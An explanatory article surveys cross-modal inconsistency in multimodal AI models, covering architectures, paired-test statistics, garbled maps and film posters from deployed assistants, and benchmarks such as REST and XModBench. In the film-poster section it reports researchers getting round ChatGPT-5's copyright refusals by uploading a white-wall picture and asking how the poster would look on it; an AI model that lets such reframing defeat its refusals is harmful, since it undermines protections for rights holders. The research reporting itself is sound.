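# When a Multimodal Model Knows Something in One Modality and Gets It Wrong in Another

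## Modalities, unified models and paired tests

A multimodal model is an AI system that handles more than one form of information, or modality, such as text, images or sound. Some can produce both text and images, so a user can ask about the same thing twice, once for a written answer and once for a drawing. The two results do not always match. Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that BAGEL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered a question about a spatial relation in a scene but got that relation wrong when it drew the scene. OmniGen, another open model, showed the opposite failure, drawing details of an object but not recognising those details when asked about them.

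Researchers call it cross-modal inconsistency when a model's answer changes with the modality of the question or of the answer, although the content stays the same. They use "understanding" to mean answering in text, often about an image, and "generation" to mean producing an image; neither term implies comprehension. A model that does both is called a unified multimodal model, though how unified it is depends on its design.

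### Three ways to build a system that talks and draws

A language model is autoregressive, meaning it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and predicts each token from all the earlier ones. The probability of a sequence is p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. The same method works for images once an encoder has turned each image into a sequence of entries from a fixed codebook. The model predicts the entries in order, and a decoder turns them back into pixels.

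In diffusion, by contrast, a network learns to reverse a process that adds a little random noise to a picture at each of many steps until only noise remains. To make a new picture, the network starts from noise and removes it gradually, guided by a condition such as an encoding of the prompt. In a May 2025 survey, *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that autoregressive models were dominant in text and diffusion models were ahead in image quality, which helps explain why so many systems combine the two.

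In the simplest combination, a prompt hand-off, an assistant writes a prompt and sends it to a separate image generator. OpenAI's developer documentation describes this setup for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 language model that rewrites the user's request and calls a GPT-Image-2.5 model as a tool. One sample request asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal is wearing the scarf. A sample rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. The language model's knowledge of otters can affect the drawing only if it is included in the prompt or an attached image. An investigator can read the prompt to check whether it already contained an error.

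In a joined system, the language model passes numbers to the image generator instead of a sentence. As it processes the request, it computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that encode what it has read. A small network converts these into the format that a diffusion generator expects, and the generator uses them as its condition. This route from the language model to the generator is the conditioning path. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) calls this design shallow fusion and gives UniWorld-V1, OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image as examples. *Argus-Unified* (2026) describes systems that place a separate diffusion model on top of a pretrained one as loosely coupled and does not count them as fully unified. According to *DiFuse* (2026), representations from the understanding side commonly steer generation, but the generator's intermediate representations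 rarely return to help with understanding. A visual detail stored only in the generator would then have no obvious way into a text answer.

The third option is a single backbone, one large network that processes text and image tokens together. Chameleon and Emu3 predict both kinds of token autoregressively. Transfusion and BAGEL also run both through one transformer, the standard architecture of language models, but use diffusion to produce the image. Some of these models share only part of the network. Janus-Pro has separate visual pathways for reading images and for generating them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* that BAGEL keeps duplicate parameters for understanding and generation, which interact through attention, the step in which tokens use information from one another. *Towards Physics of Multimodal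 Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and Oxford that trained backbones on text and images from the start, notes that most unified models began as fully trained language models and had vision added later.

"The same model" can mean several things. With a prompt hand-off, it means little more than a shared product name, and a mismatch between the words and the drawing is a difference between two models. In a joined system, the language part contributes to both the words and the drawing, but the image generator contributes only to the drawing. In a single backbone, the mismatch arises inside one network, which puzzles researchers. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) use the term "modal aphasia" for a model's failure to describe in words what it can draw accurately. In *Modal Aphasia*, they argue that components trained independently have little reason to learn the same concepts, but they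 were surprised that a mismatch could persist after joint training.

Researchers classify these models in different ways. Zhao and colleagues sort them by generating technique (diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid), while *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) sorts them by how the diffusion part couples with the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues place OmniGen2 and BLIP3-o in a "pure" autoregressive family, but other researchers describe both as language models that feed a diffusion generator. Any finding that one family is more consistent than another therefore depends on how the models were classified.

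Outsiders often cannot tell which design a commercial system uses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described image generation as embedded natively in GPT-4o, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3 series, but that description does not specify most of the architecture. Aerni and colleagues cite *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), an outside study of GPT-4o's image generation that examines the question more closely, but they call it speculative. They ran their own experiments on ChatGPT-5, whose architecture they also did not know. They inferred that it represents text and images in a common space, partly because it could edit a picture accurately across several messages. That seems weaker evidence than they suggest, because OpenAI's present image tool also edits pictures across turns, and it does so by having the language model call a separately named image model.

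The architecture of later releases is also unclear. In April 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method or a hybrid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data and safety measures but does not describe the architecture. Researchers sometimes add to the confusion by pairing separate models themselves. Wang and colleagues' "GPT" entry, for example, uses GPT-5 for text answers and GPT-Image-1.5 for drawing. They report the two scores separately and give no agreement score for the pair.

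### Three comparisons that look alike

One kind of test changes the form of the question, which can be typed text, a photograph of the same words, or speech, but keeps the answer in text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), for example, examines the performance gap that appears when a model receives text as pixels. A lower score on the pixel version may mean only that the model misread the image, not that it lacks knowledge of the subject.

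Another kind of paired test keeps the question fixed and changes the form of the answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 2,164 questions from nine existing text datasets and asked models to answer each one twice, once in text and once as an image with the answer written legibly in it. A model can fail the image version because it can't spell in images, so they added a control that gives the model the correct answer and asks it only to render it. If a model renders given answers well but can't produce an image that answers the question, poor lettering is unlikely to be the cause. OpenAI used a similar method when it assessed ChatGPT Images 2.5 for dangerous capabilities. It gave the image models biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models, had them draw a picture containing a visible scratchpad and a final answer, and graded only the final answer.

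Recall from memory is the most demanding comparison. The model gets only a name, with no picture or description, and everything else has to come from training. Aerni and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 the titles of famous films and asked it to generate each poster and to describe it, using separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other. Recall also changes the form of the answer, so the categories overlap, but a wrong description can't result from misreading an image.

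In some benchmarks, both the input and the output change between the paired tests. Wang and colleagues start from a photograph and extract a list of facts about its objects, their attributes and their relations. In the understanding test, the model looks at the photograph and answers questions. In the generation test, it draws the scene from a written description that already contains the facts. BAGEL's trouble with the spatial relation is therefore a gap between seeing and drawing, which is not quite the same as knowing something and being unable to draw it.

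### The four outcomes of a paired test

A paired test gives a model the same item in two or more modalities and compares the results item by item. With words and pictures, each item has four possible outcomes: the model is right in both, right in words only, right in the picture only, or right in neither. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count these four outcomes in GapEval, a benchmark whose questions can each be answered in text or with an image.

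An invented example shows why the item-by-item record matters. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right in words and 80 of the same 100 right in pictures. The averages are identical, and all of the following are possible:

| How the errors overlap | Both right | Words only | Picture only | Neither | Right in only one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same 20 items fail in both | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | **0** |
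| Errors fall independently | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | **32** |
| No item fails in both | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | **40** |

The maximum is 40 because the model makes only 20 errors in each modality, and it reaches 40 when no item is wrong in both. More generally, the accuracies p and q in the two modalities determine only a range for the share of items the model gets right in exactly one modality, from |p − q| to the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

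The usual significance test does not solve this problem. OpenAI's system card compares image models on identical prompts with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the items where two results differ and checks whether they favor one side more than chance would explain. In the last row of the table, 20 items favor each side, so the test would show no difference. That is correct for the averages, but it does not show that the results split on 40 items.

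Some splits come from chance rather than modality. Models usually pick their outputs with some randomness, so the same question asked twice in text can get a right answer and then a wrong one. If a model had an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at every item, two rounds in text would split on about 32 of 100 items. Wang, Chen and colleagues sampled each question ten times in each modality, which makes the averages steadier. But to attribute the splits to modality, one would also want to know how often two runs in the same modality disagree.

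The "neither" column also combines two kinds of error, because it records only whether each answer is right. If the right answer is a mouse, a model that writes "rat" and draws a rat is wrong but consistent, while a model that writes "rat" and draws a rabbit contradicts itself. A measure of agreement distinguishes these cases, but it scores a model higher for making the same mistake in both modalities. For this reason, Wang, Zekas and colleagues report two versions of agreement, one of them weighted by accuracy.

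### Fine-tuning, judge models and chance

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of deployed assistants, which might include thousands of copies of a poster but hardly any descriptions of it. Fine-tuning gives researchers more control. They continue training a model on a small set of new examples, such as invented names paired with portraits, so they know what new material it was trained on and in which modality. They can also choose which parts of the model to update. Aerni and colleagues updated only the language backbones of two open models, so whatever the models learned during fine-tuning had to be stored there.

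For thousands of images, another AI system, called a judge model, usually marks the answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-mini, on 200 samples and found that it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. That is a respectable average, but marking errors matter more in paired tests. If the judge erred on 8% of answers at random, independently in each modality, a model with no real splits would still appear to have about 15 in every 100 items (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). Real errors may well cluster in one modality, for instance if pictures are harder to mark than text, and the judge alone could then create a difference between the modalities.

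Chance level is the score that guessing would earn. With five equally likely options, it is 20%. It can differ even between questions in the same experiment. In Aerni and colleagues' tests on made-up words for visual concepts, guessing would get about 14% of the shape questions and 25% of the position questions right, so a score of 20% would be slightly above chance for shapes but below it for positions. Guesses are much less likely to be right on open questions. When a test pairs multiple-choice text questions with free drawing, lucky guesses on the text questions therefore move some items from "picture only" to "both right", which makes the measured split smaller than the real one.

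## Mistakes seen in deployed assistants

Much of the evidence about public assistants comes from users who posted a strange picture that an assistant had made. Few of them also asked the assistant for the same information in writing, so most of these reports don't show whether it could have answered correctly in text.

### State names and presidents

Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine* reported that within days of GPT-5's release in early August 2025, people were getting it to produce badly labelled maps of the United States and Australia. The technology news site The Register asked GPT-5 to "generate a map of the USA with each state named". The sizes and shapes of the states were right, but Oregon was labelled "Onegon", Oklahoma was labelled "Gelahbrin", and only Montana and Kansas had their correct names. The linguist Mark Liberman quoted this result in Language Log's *Chain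 of thought hallucination?* (2025) and tried the same prompt. His map was somewhat better, though it labelled North Dakota "MOROTA". When he asked GPT-5 for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas, it made no errors.

Timelines of US presidents were even worse. The Register's had only 26 presidents, including a "Willian H. Brusen" listed as holding office in 1991. Liberman's had no dates and several invented names. GPT-5 then wrote that the timeline contained incorrect and fictional names and offered to correct it. Liberman gave up after the eighth version.

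There are at least two possible explanations for a correct list and a wrong map. The image generator may have received the names but been unable to spell them, and "Onegon" looks like that sort of mistake. Or the language model may have asked only for a map with every state named, leaving the generator to supply the fifty names itself. "Gelahbrin" seems to fit this explanation better, since it looks more like an invention than a misspelling. The prompt that ChatGPT sent to its image generator, if it sent one, might have shown which explanation was right, but neither The Register nor Liberman had it.

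Chance also affected whether errors appeared. Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* (2025) describes an image of stacked books with the names "SMAKESPEARE" and "TONI MOEKISON" on the spines. When Liberman asked for another version without mentioning the errors, the names were right. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) reports that GPT-5 also mislabelled body parts in pictures it drew, but did an acceptable job on the one picture Liberman uploaded for labelling. One success is limited evidence, but it fits the idea that the errors came from drawing and labelling together, not from ignorance of where body parts are.

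The text results also depend on the question. GPT-5 listed the states correctly, but its text answers might have looked much less reliable if Liberman had asked about spelling. That same week, users found it miscounting the letter B in "blueberry". Other assistants had similar trouble with state names. When Gizmodo asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash how many state names contain an R, it answered 34 and then listed 22, including Wyoming, which has no R.

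### A map of Africa

A more public failure came in July 2026, when the US State Department showed a map of Africa at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro. The map had lines connecting six country names to places, and *State Department says it made an unfortunate error when it mislabeled countries* (Hansler, 2026) reported that all six were wrong. Semafor's *US State Dept mislabels every country on Africa map* noted that the map showed Nigeria as landlocked and put Mozambique in the Horn of Africa. Reuters found a watermark showing that the image was made with OpenAI's tools.

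The reported errors are in where the labels were placed, not how they were spelled. A commenter on Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) compared the map with an atlas and argued that the colored areas roughly followed river basins. The area labelled Uganda, for example, had Lake Victoria in the middle. Liberman replied that the OpenAI program had apparently chosen a drainage map and put country names on it. This is plausible, but the reports don't include the prompt, the model version, or a written answer from the same assistant about where these countries are, and a person may have edited the slide afterwards. The case is good evidence that an OpenAI tool was involved in a badly wrong picture in 2026, but weak evidence of cross-modal inconsistency.

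### Full wine glasses and clock faces

Wine glasses and clocks became popular tests because photographs of them are so uniform. *All benchmarks*, by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models, explains that almost every wine photo in the training data shows a glass about a third full, so image models tend to draw that even when the prompt asks for a glass filled to the brim. Clocks have the same problem because advertisers usually set watches to 10:10, so that the hands frame the maker's logo instead of covering it. When Analytics India Magazine asked DALL·E 3 for a clock showing 6:30, it got two clocks showing 10:10, and the FLUX.1 model made a similar mistake.

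Unlike a request for a map of the states, which leaves the model to supply the names from memory, a request for a full glass already contains the answer. The model only has to follow an instruction that goes against most of its training pictures. A glass that comes out a third full therefore shows poor control over the drawing, but is weak evidence about whether the model knows the fact.

Some of these failures also disappear with effort. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher reports that ordinary prompts to OpenAI's April 2026 image model did not produce a seven-legged spider, but later added that it was possible.

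### What the image models of late 2026 still get wrong

OpenAI has acknowledged some of these weaknesses. When it released Images 2.0 in April 2026, it warned of trouble with origami guides, Rubik's Cubes and diagram labels, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) said that images containing real-world information had become more accurate, but gave no figure.

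The most recent comparison comes from Meow Apps, a software developer whose WordPress plugin offers the models it tested. In December 2026, its *AI image model comparison* (2026) gave nine models the same four prompts and took the first image each time. One prompt asked for a cutaway of an engine with eight labelled parts, and another for an illustrated map of the Japanese town of Onomichi. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from August 2025, still got words wrong, labelling a "Camchaft" and an "Exhaust rod". The newest models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1, both from November 2026, made no such errors.

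So garbled lettering like "Onegon" seems to be largely a problem of 2025. But the prompts for the engine and the town listed every label to print, while the prompt for the map of the United States named no states. The comparison therefore tests lettering and, to some extent, placement, but not whether a model can recall fifty names and put each in the right place.

Other requests still separate the models. According to OpenRouter's *GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst* (2026), OpenAI's more precise September model tied for first of 60 on the full wine glass but for 44th on four playing cards in a set order. OpenRouter's *Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image)* reports that Google's model tied for first on the cards, for tenth on the glass, and for 50th on an airport sign with the same word in four scripts. These ranks don't show how closely each image matched the request. A model in tenth place might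 have filled the glass almost to the brim or left it a third full.

Clocks are harder to judge. *OpenAI's Image 2 Just Killed the King*, an enthusiastic review of GPT Image 2, describes a picture of a glass filled to the top beside a clock that read "close to 3:50", as the prompt had asked. That is much better than 10:10, but it is only one picture, and no one appears to have published a clock test of the November 2026 models. None of these retests included the same question in writing, so they measure how well models draw rather than how well their drawings agree with their written answers.

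### Nine film posters

Aerni and colleagues looked for the opposite mismatch in *Modal Aphasia* (October 2025). They expected it to be easiest to find with images that appear often in training data but are rarely described there in detail, such as film posters, album covers and sports club logos. They chose nine famous, detailed film posters: *The Dark Knight*, *The Matrix*, *Inception*, *Back to the Future*, *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, the first two *Star Wars* films, and the first and third *The Lord of the Rings* films. To avoid confusion between versions, they asked for the US theatrical poster by title and year, adding the artist's name where necessary.

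ChatGPT-5 often refused to draw the posters because of copyright. Aerni and colleagues worked around this by uploading a picture of a white wall and asking how the poster would look on it. In a new conversation, they asked for a detailed and accurate written description and told the model not to mention anything that wasn't on the poster. They used the version of the ChatGPT website available on 22 August 2025 and checked by hand that the model had not searched the web.

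To mark a picture and a paragraph on the same scale, the researchers used a single list of requirements, or rubric, for each poster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 compared the image and the description separately with the original poster and noted what was right, wrong, missing or invented. It then merged these notes into one rubric and graded both outputs against it. The researchers ran this procedure three times for each poster and checked and corrected the rubrics by hand. They were lenient about faces, because ChatGPT-5 seemed to alter the actors' faces, and they marked no lettering except the title.

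The *Harry Potter* rubric lists 13 things that should be on the poster and four that should not. Leaving out a required detail, such as the stone arches of Hogwarts, is an omission. A minor hallucination gets a real detail wrong. On the poster, Harry holds the Sword of Gryffindor, but the description said he held a lit wand. A major hallucination adds something that isn't there, and the description added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and Fawkes the phoenix. All four are in the film, so the description reads like a sensible guess based on knowledge of the story rather than on the poster.

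Averaged over the three grading runs, the descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the images about 6%. Around three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were hallucinations, although the prompt had favored accuracy over completeness. Minor hallucinations were about five times as common in the descriptions as in the images, and major ones appeared only in the descriptions. The study also gives the counts for one of the runs, which add up as follows across the nine posters:

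| Result in one grading run | Descriptions | Images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requirements met | 80 of 143 | 137 of 143 |
| Omissions | 19 of 122 | 3 of 122 |
| Minor hallucinations | 24 of 122 | 3 of 122 |
| Major hallucinations | 20 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The last row exaggerates the difference between descriptions and images. No one can list everything that a poster doesn't show, so Aerni and colleagues built the list of forbidden items from invented details that the judge had already noticed in the outputs. Nearly all of those details came from the descriptions, so it's unsurprising that the descriptions failed nearly all of those items. The 21 items also raise the overall error rate for text and lower it for images. Without them, the descriptions fail 43 of 122 requirements (35%) and the images fail 6 (5%). The gap is smaller but still about sevenfold, and the descriptions did worse on all nine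 posters.

The three runs graded the same ChatGPT answers, so the error bars show how much the gradings differed, not how much a second description of the same poster might have differed from the first. When ChatGPT offered more than one picture, the researchers kept the more accurate one, though they found the differences minor. They did not select among descriptions in this way. The grading varied a little between runs. In the run with published counts, the descriptions of both *Star Wars* posters contained more omissions than hallucinations, whereas the three-run averages showed more hallucinations than omissions for every poster.

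In September 2025, the team tried to reduce the errors by telling ChatGPT-5 to visualize each poster before describing it. The descriptions still had far more errors than the images, and the major hallucinations still appeared only in the descriptions. However, ChatGPT-5 could not generate an image while it was reasoning, so the instruction did not give it a picture to look at.

### Other explanations for the poster gap

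A gap this large is unlikely to come from grading errors, but its cause is less clear. The study covers only one assistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3, Grok 4 and the two open models used elsewhere in the paper could not reproduce the posters accurately. Aerni and colleagues excluded them because, by their definition, modal aphasia requires an accurate picture. This is reasonable if the aim is to find an example, but it means they chose a model and posters for which the pictures were likely to be right, then checked the words. This method is very unlikely to find the reverse case, where the words are right and the picture is wrong. The 6% therefore doesn't show how accurate ChatGPT-5's pictures were in general, and in the same month the same product misspelled Oregon as "Onegon" in a picture.

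ChatGPT-5's architecture is undisclosed, so it may have passed requests to a separate image generator. In that case, the title alone could have been enough to produce the poster, and the language model would not have needed any information about what was on it. Aerni and colleagues reply that even a separate generator would probably work from representations that the system could also turn into text. That may be true, but the poster results don't test it.

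The researchers raise training data as another possible explanation. A web page is more likely to show a film's title next to its poster than next to a written description of the poster. If this explains the finding, it would still be interesting, because it would mean that learning the picture didn't make up for the missing text. But that would be different from a model learning both equally well and being able to access only one.

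The pictures fit this account. Apart from the faces, they matched the originals almost pixel for pixel, so ChatGPT-5 may have been reproducing a memorized image. A system could copy the shape of a sword into Harry's hand even if nothing it had stored would let it say in text that he is holding one.

No one appears to have repeated the poster test on a newer assistant. Repeating it with several pictures and descriptions per poster would show whether the gap has persisted and how much of it was due to chance. Because such a test could not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data, Aerni and colleagues also fine-tuned open models.

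## One question asked as text, image or sound

The poster test relied on ChatGPT-5's memory, so no one could tell what information it had. A simpler test supplies all the information and changes only its form, for example from typed text to a picture or a recording. If the content is the same, a model that uses every form equally well should give the same answer each time.

### An early test with graphs and chessboards

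*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess, and presents each one as an image and in at least one text version. A mathematical function, for instance, appears as a plotted curve, a formula and a line of code. On average, Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 percentage points higher with text than with images, GPT-4 Turbo 18.7 points higher and Gemini 1.0 Pro 14.9 points higher.

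These averages somewhat overstate performance on text, because they use the best-performing text format in each subject. GPT-4 Turbo identified the winner of a chess game correctly 85.7% of the time from PGN, a notation that normally lists the moves, but only 50.4% of the time from either of the other two text notations. It scored 54.3% from a picture of the final board. The moves may reveal things that the final position doesn't, so the versions were probably not fully equivalent. On one task, GPT-4 Turbo did better with pictures than with text. It could tell convex from concave functions 74.8% of the time from plots and about 66% from formulas or code.

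### REST: typed questions and pictures of them

In *Same Content, Different Answers* (December 2025), van Sprang, Samson and colleagues tried to rule out misreading as the cause of such gaps with a benchmark called REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests). It gives a model each question in three forms. The text condition uses only typed text. The image condition shows the whole question as black letters on a white background. The mixed condition shows part of the question as an image and gives the rest, such as the answer options, as typed text.

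In a separate request, the model has to transcribe the text in the picture. The main results include only questions for which it transcribed every letter and digit correctly. This check shows that the model can read the text when copying it, but it could still misread a digit when solving the problem.

Most of the questions come from three existing sets: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). The researchers left out long questions and any with mathematical typesetting, which are harder to transcribe. They also wrote 150 new puzzles, called SOEBENCH, because models might have seen the older questions as text during training. Each puzzle gives three to five equations, such as 2A + B = 15, in which the letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. The model has to work out the value of an expression such as 3B − A + 2C.

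Three measures summarize the results. Let N be the number of questions, S the number with the same answer in all three conditions, R₁ the number answered correctly in at least one condition, and R₃ the number answered correctly in all three.

- Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) = S / N. This is the share of questions with matching answers, right or wrong.
- Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) = (R₁ − R₃) / R₁. Of the questions that the model got right at least once, this is the share that it also got wrong at least once.
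- Max Modal Coverage (MMC) = R₁ / N. This is the share of questions that the model got right at least once, which lucky guesses can inflate.

For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an MMC of 85.9% and a CFR of 57.3% on the arithmetic problems, so it was right in all three conditions on about 36.7% of them (85.9% × (1 − 0.573)). Its RER was 37.5%, so nearly all of its matching answers were correct. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had an RER of 20.3% on the same problems but was right in all three conditions on only about 0.2% of them, so nearly all of its matching answers were wrong.

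The table gives the average RER and CFR across the four question sets, along with accuracy on the new equations. All figures are percentages.

| Model | RER | CFR | Equations as text | Equations as image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 98.7 | 97.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 87.2 | 75.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
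| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8 | 21.3 | 84.0 | 76.0 |
| Mistral Small | 73.6 | 23.9 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3 | 26.0 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 31.7 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.9 | 42.3 | 75.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 35.9 | 60.9 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.9 | 63.7 | 14.0 | 33.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4 | 79.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
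| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 13.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The lowest scores in the table are weak evidence about the effect of modality. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored close to the 25% guessing level on MMLU, and when asked to transcribe the equations, it repeated the example from the prompt. The leading models' results are more informative. GPT-5-mini gave matching answers to about nine questions in ten, but failed in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions it could answer in another.

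Models usually did better with text on the older question sets. GPT-4o mini scored 84.4% on typed MMLU questions and 77.0% on pictures of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 79.4% with text to 50.5% with images on the arithmetic problems. But InternVL3-14B did slightly better with images on all three sets. On the new equation puzzles, six of the 15 models did better with images, most clearly InternVL3-2B. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude from these puzzles that models are inherently better with text, which seems too strong. Several of the gaps, in either direction, amount to only one or two of the 150 puzzles.

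A model can also score about the same in every format and still give different answers to the same question. Mistral Small solved 60.7% of the equations as text, 62.0% as images and 62.0% in mixed form, but its three answers matched on only 41.3% of the puzzles.

Increasing model size made little difference. InternVL3-78B reached an RER of 80.8%, not much above the 14B version, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored slightly below the 32B version. The researchers asked every model to think step by step, but they turned off or minimized the built-in reasoning of GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so these three models might be more consistent in normal use.

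### Resolution, colour and font

A companion benchmark, REST+, renders each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten images. Nine combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured letters. More images create more chances for a mismatch, so scores should be lower. GPT-5-mini's RER was 85.8% on the MMLU part of REST and 67.6% on REST+. InternVL3-14B had the highest REST+ score, 72.1%.

Low resolution hurt some models mainly by making the text hard to read. When the resolution dropped from 200 to 50 dots per inch, the share of pictures that Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed correctly fell from 94.3% to 57.4%, and its RER fell from 76.3% to 53.6%. Among the pictures it transcribed correctly, its RER was slightly higher at the lower resolution. But GPT-5-mini's RER fell from 84.0% to 75.1% even among correctly transcribed pictures, so legibility doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

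The evidence on colour is weaker. Van Sprang and colleagues report that most models did better with red or yellow letters than with black ones. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 86.8% with red and 81.9% with black. But each question appeared in only one of six colours, so the red score comes from about 180 questions and the black score from all 1,085. Chance alone could move a score based on 180 questions by about five points. Every model also saw the same red questions, so if those happened to be easy, many models would seem to benefit from red. Showing the same questions in both red and black would settle whether the colour helps.

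Font made little difference in REST+, where most models' accuracy varied by less than two points. *Reading, Not Thinking* found differences of up to 47 points and attributes the contrast to its own focus on accuracy instead of consistency, but REST+ measured accuracy too. A likelier reason is that *Reading, Not Thinking* included a font that imitates handwriting, which caused the largest drops.

### Transcribing before solving

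REST tested whether models do better on pictures when they write out the text before solving the problem, and the results were mixed. GPT-5-mini gained about one point on each question set. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on the equations but lost 3.5 on MMLU. InternVL3-2B improved from 53.1% to 64.6% on the arithmetic problems but fell from 33.3% to 9.3% on the equations.

*Reading, Not Thinking* separated reading a problem from solving it. InternVL3-8B solved 42.5% of arithmetic problems shown as pictures. When it had to transcribe and solve each problem in a single response, it scored zero, which suggests that it stopped after transcribing or gave its answer in a form the scoring missed. When the researchers gave its transcription back to it as a new typed question, it scored 87.9%. So the model could read the problems and solve them, but it did badly when it had to do both at once.

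The main explanation in *Reading, Not Thinking* is that pictures lead models to reason less. Responses to images were 5 to 19 times shorter and often skipped the working. In 2024, Fu and colleagues had also noticed that models sometimes answered image questions directly despite instructions to reason first. To test the explanation, the study fine-tuned two open models on pictures of questions, paired with the reasoning the models had written for the typed versions. Accuracy on pictures rose to match or exceed accuracy on typed text, which is good evidence that the models already had most of the ability they needed.

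### Adding sound

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to sound. Each of its 10,220 items has a prompt, such as a dog barking, and four options. The prompt is in one modality (text, audio, or images or video) and the options are in another, which gives six combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the models tested, 70.6%, compared with 91.5% for people.

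| Prompt and options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vision prompt, text options | 88.6 | 95.6 |
| Text prompt, vision options | 79.8 | 91.8 |
| Audio prompt, text options | 71.0 | 92.4 |
| Text prompt, audio options | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| Vision prompt, audio options | 60.8 | 86.4 |
| Audio prompt, vision options | 58.9 | 91.5 |

Audio was the weakest modality. With text options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6 points lower when the prompt was a sound than when it was visual, while people scored 3.2 points lower. The benchmark's measure of the difference between text and audio is −49, which is the sum of two drops of about 28 and 21 points.

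Scores also depended on which modality was used for the prompt and which for the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher with a visual prompt and text options than with a text prompt and visual options. Comparing four pictures is more work than looking at one, and people also did worse with visual options, though by only 3.8 points. In one example, the model recognized the sound of a didgeridoo when the options were words but failed to pick the matching picture.

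Some items contain different information in each modality. One task asks the model to identify singers from a name, a portrait or a song, and someone may know a singer's voice but not their face. Mismatched answers on that task could reflect a gap in what the model has learned rather than a failure to carry the same content across modalities.

Giving a model two forms at once doesn't reliably help either. Adding sound to a visual prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.2 points but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 5.4. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reran part of IsoBench and found that text and an image together gave little or no improvement over text alone.

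### Would the answers change anyway?

A model's answers can vary by chance or with the wording or layout of a question. Van Sprang and colleagues turned off random sampling where they could, so rerunning a question should rarely have changed most models' answers. GPT-5-mini doesn't offer that setting. The study includes no repeat runs or reworded questions to show how much answers vary.

Some of their results suggest how large the problem is. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on mixed MMLU questions rose from 86.5% to 88.6% when they swapped which part of each question was typed and which was in the picture. That change is larger than the 1.5-point difference between its text and image scores. REST+ also produced many mismatched answers to pictures that differed only in appearance.

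A model can also get very different results from two pieces of text with the same content. In *IsoBench*, GPT-4 Turbo had to decide whether two points in a network were connected. It was right 75.8% of the time when given a drawing, 80.5% when given a table of numbers and 95.1% when given a description in words, such as a story about driving between cities. Switching from the table to the description, both of which are text, changed accuracy about three times as much as switching from the drawing to the table. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% of typed arithmetic problems but 55.1% when given its own transcriptions of the same problems as typed text. A difference that large probably has more to do with the format of the prompts or answers than with arithmetic.

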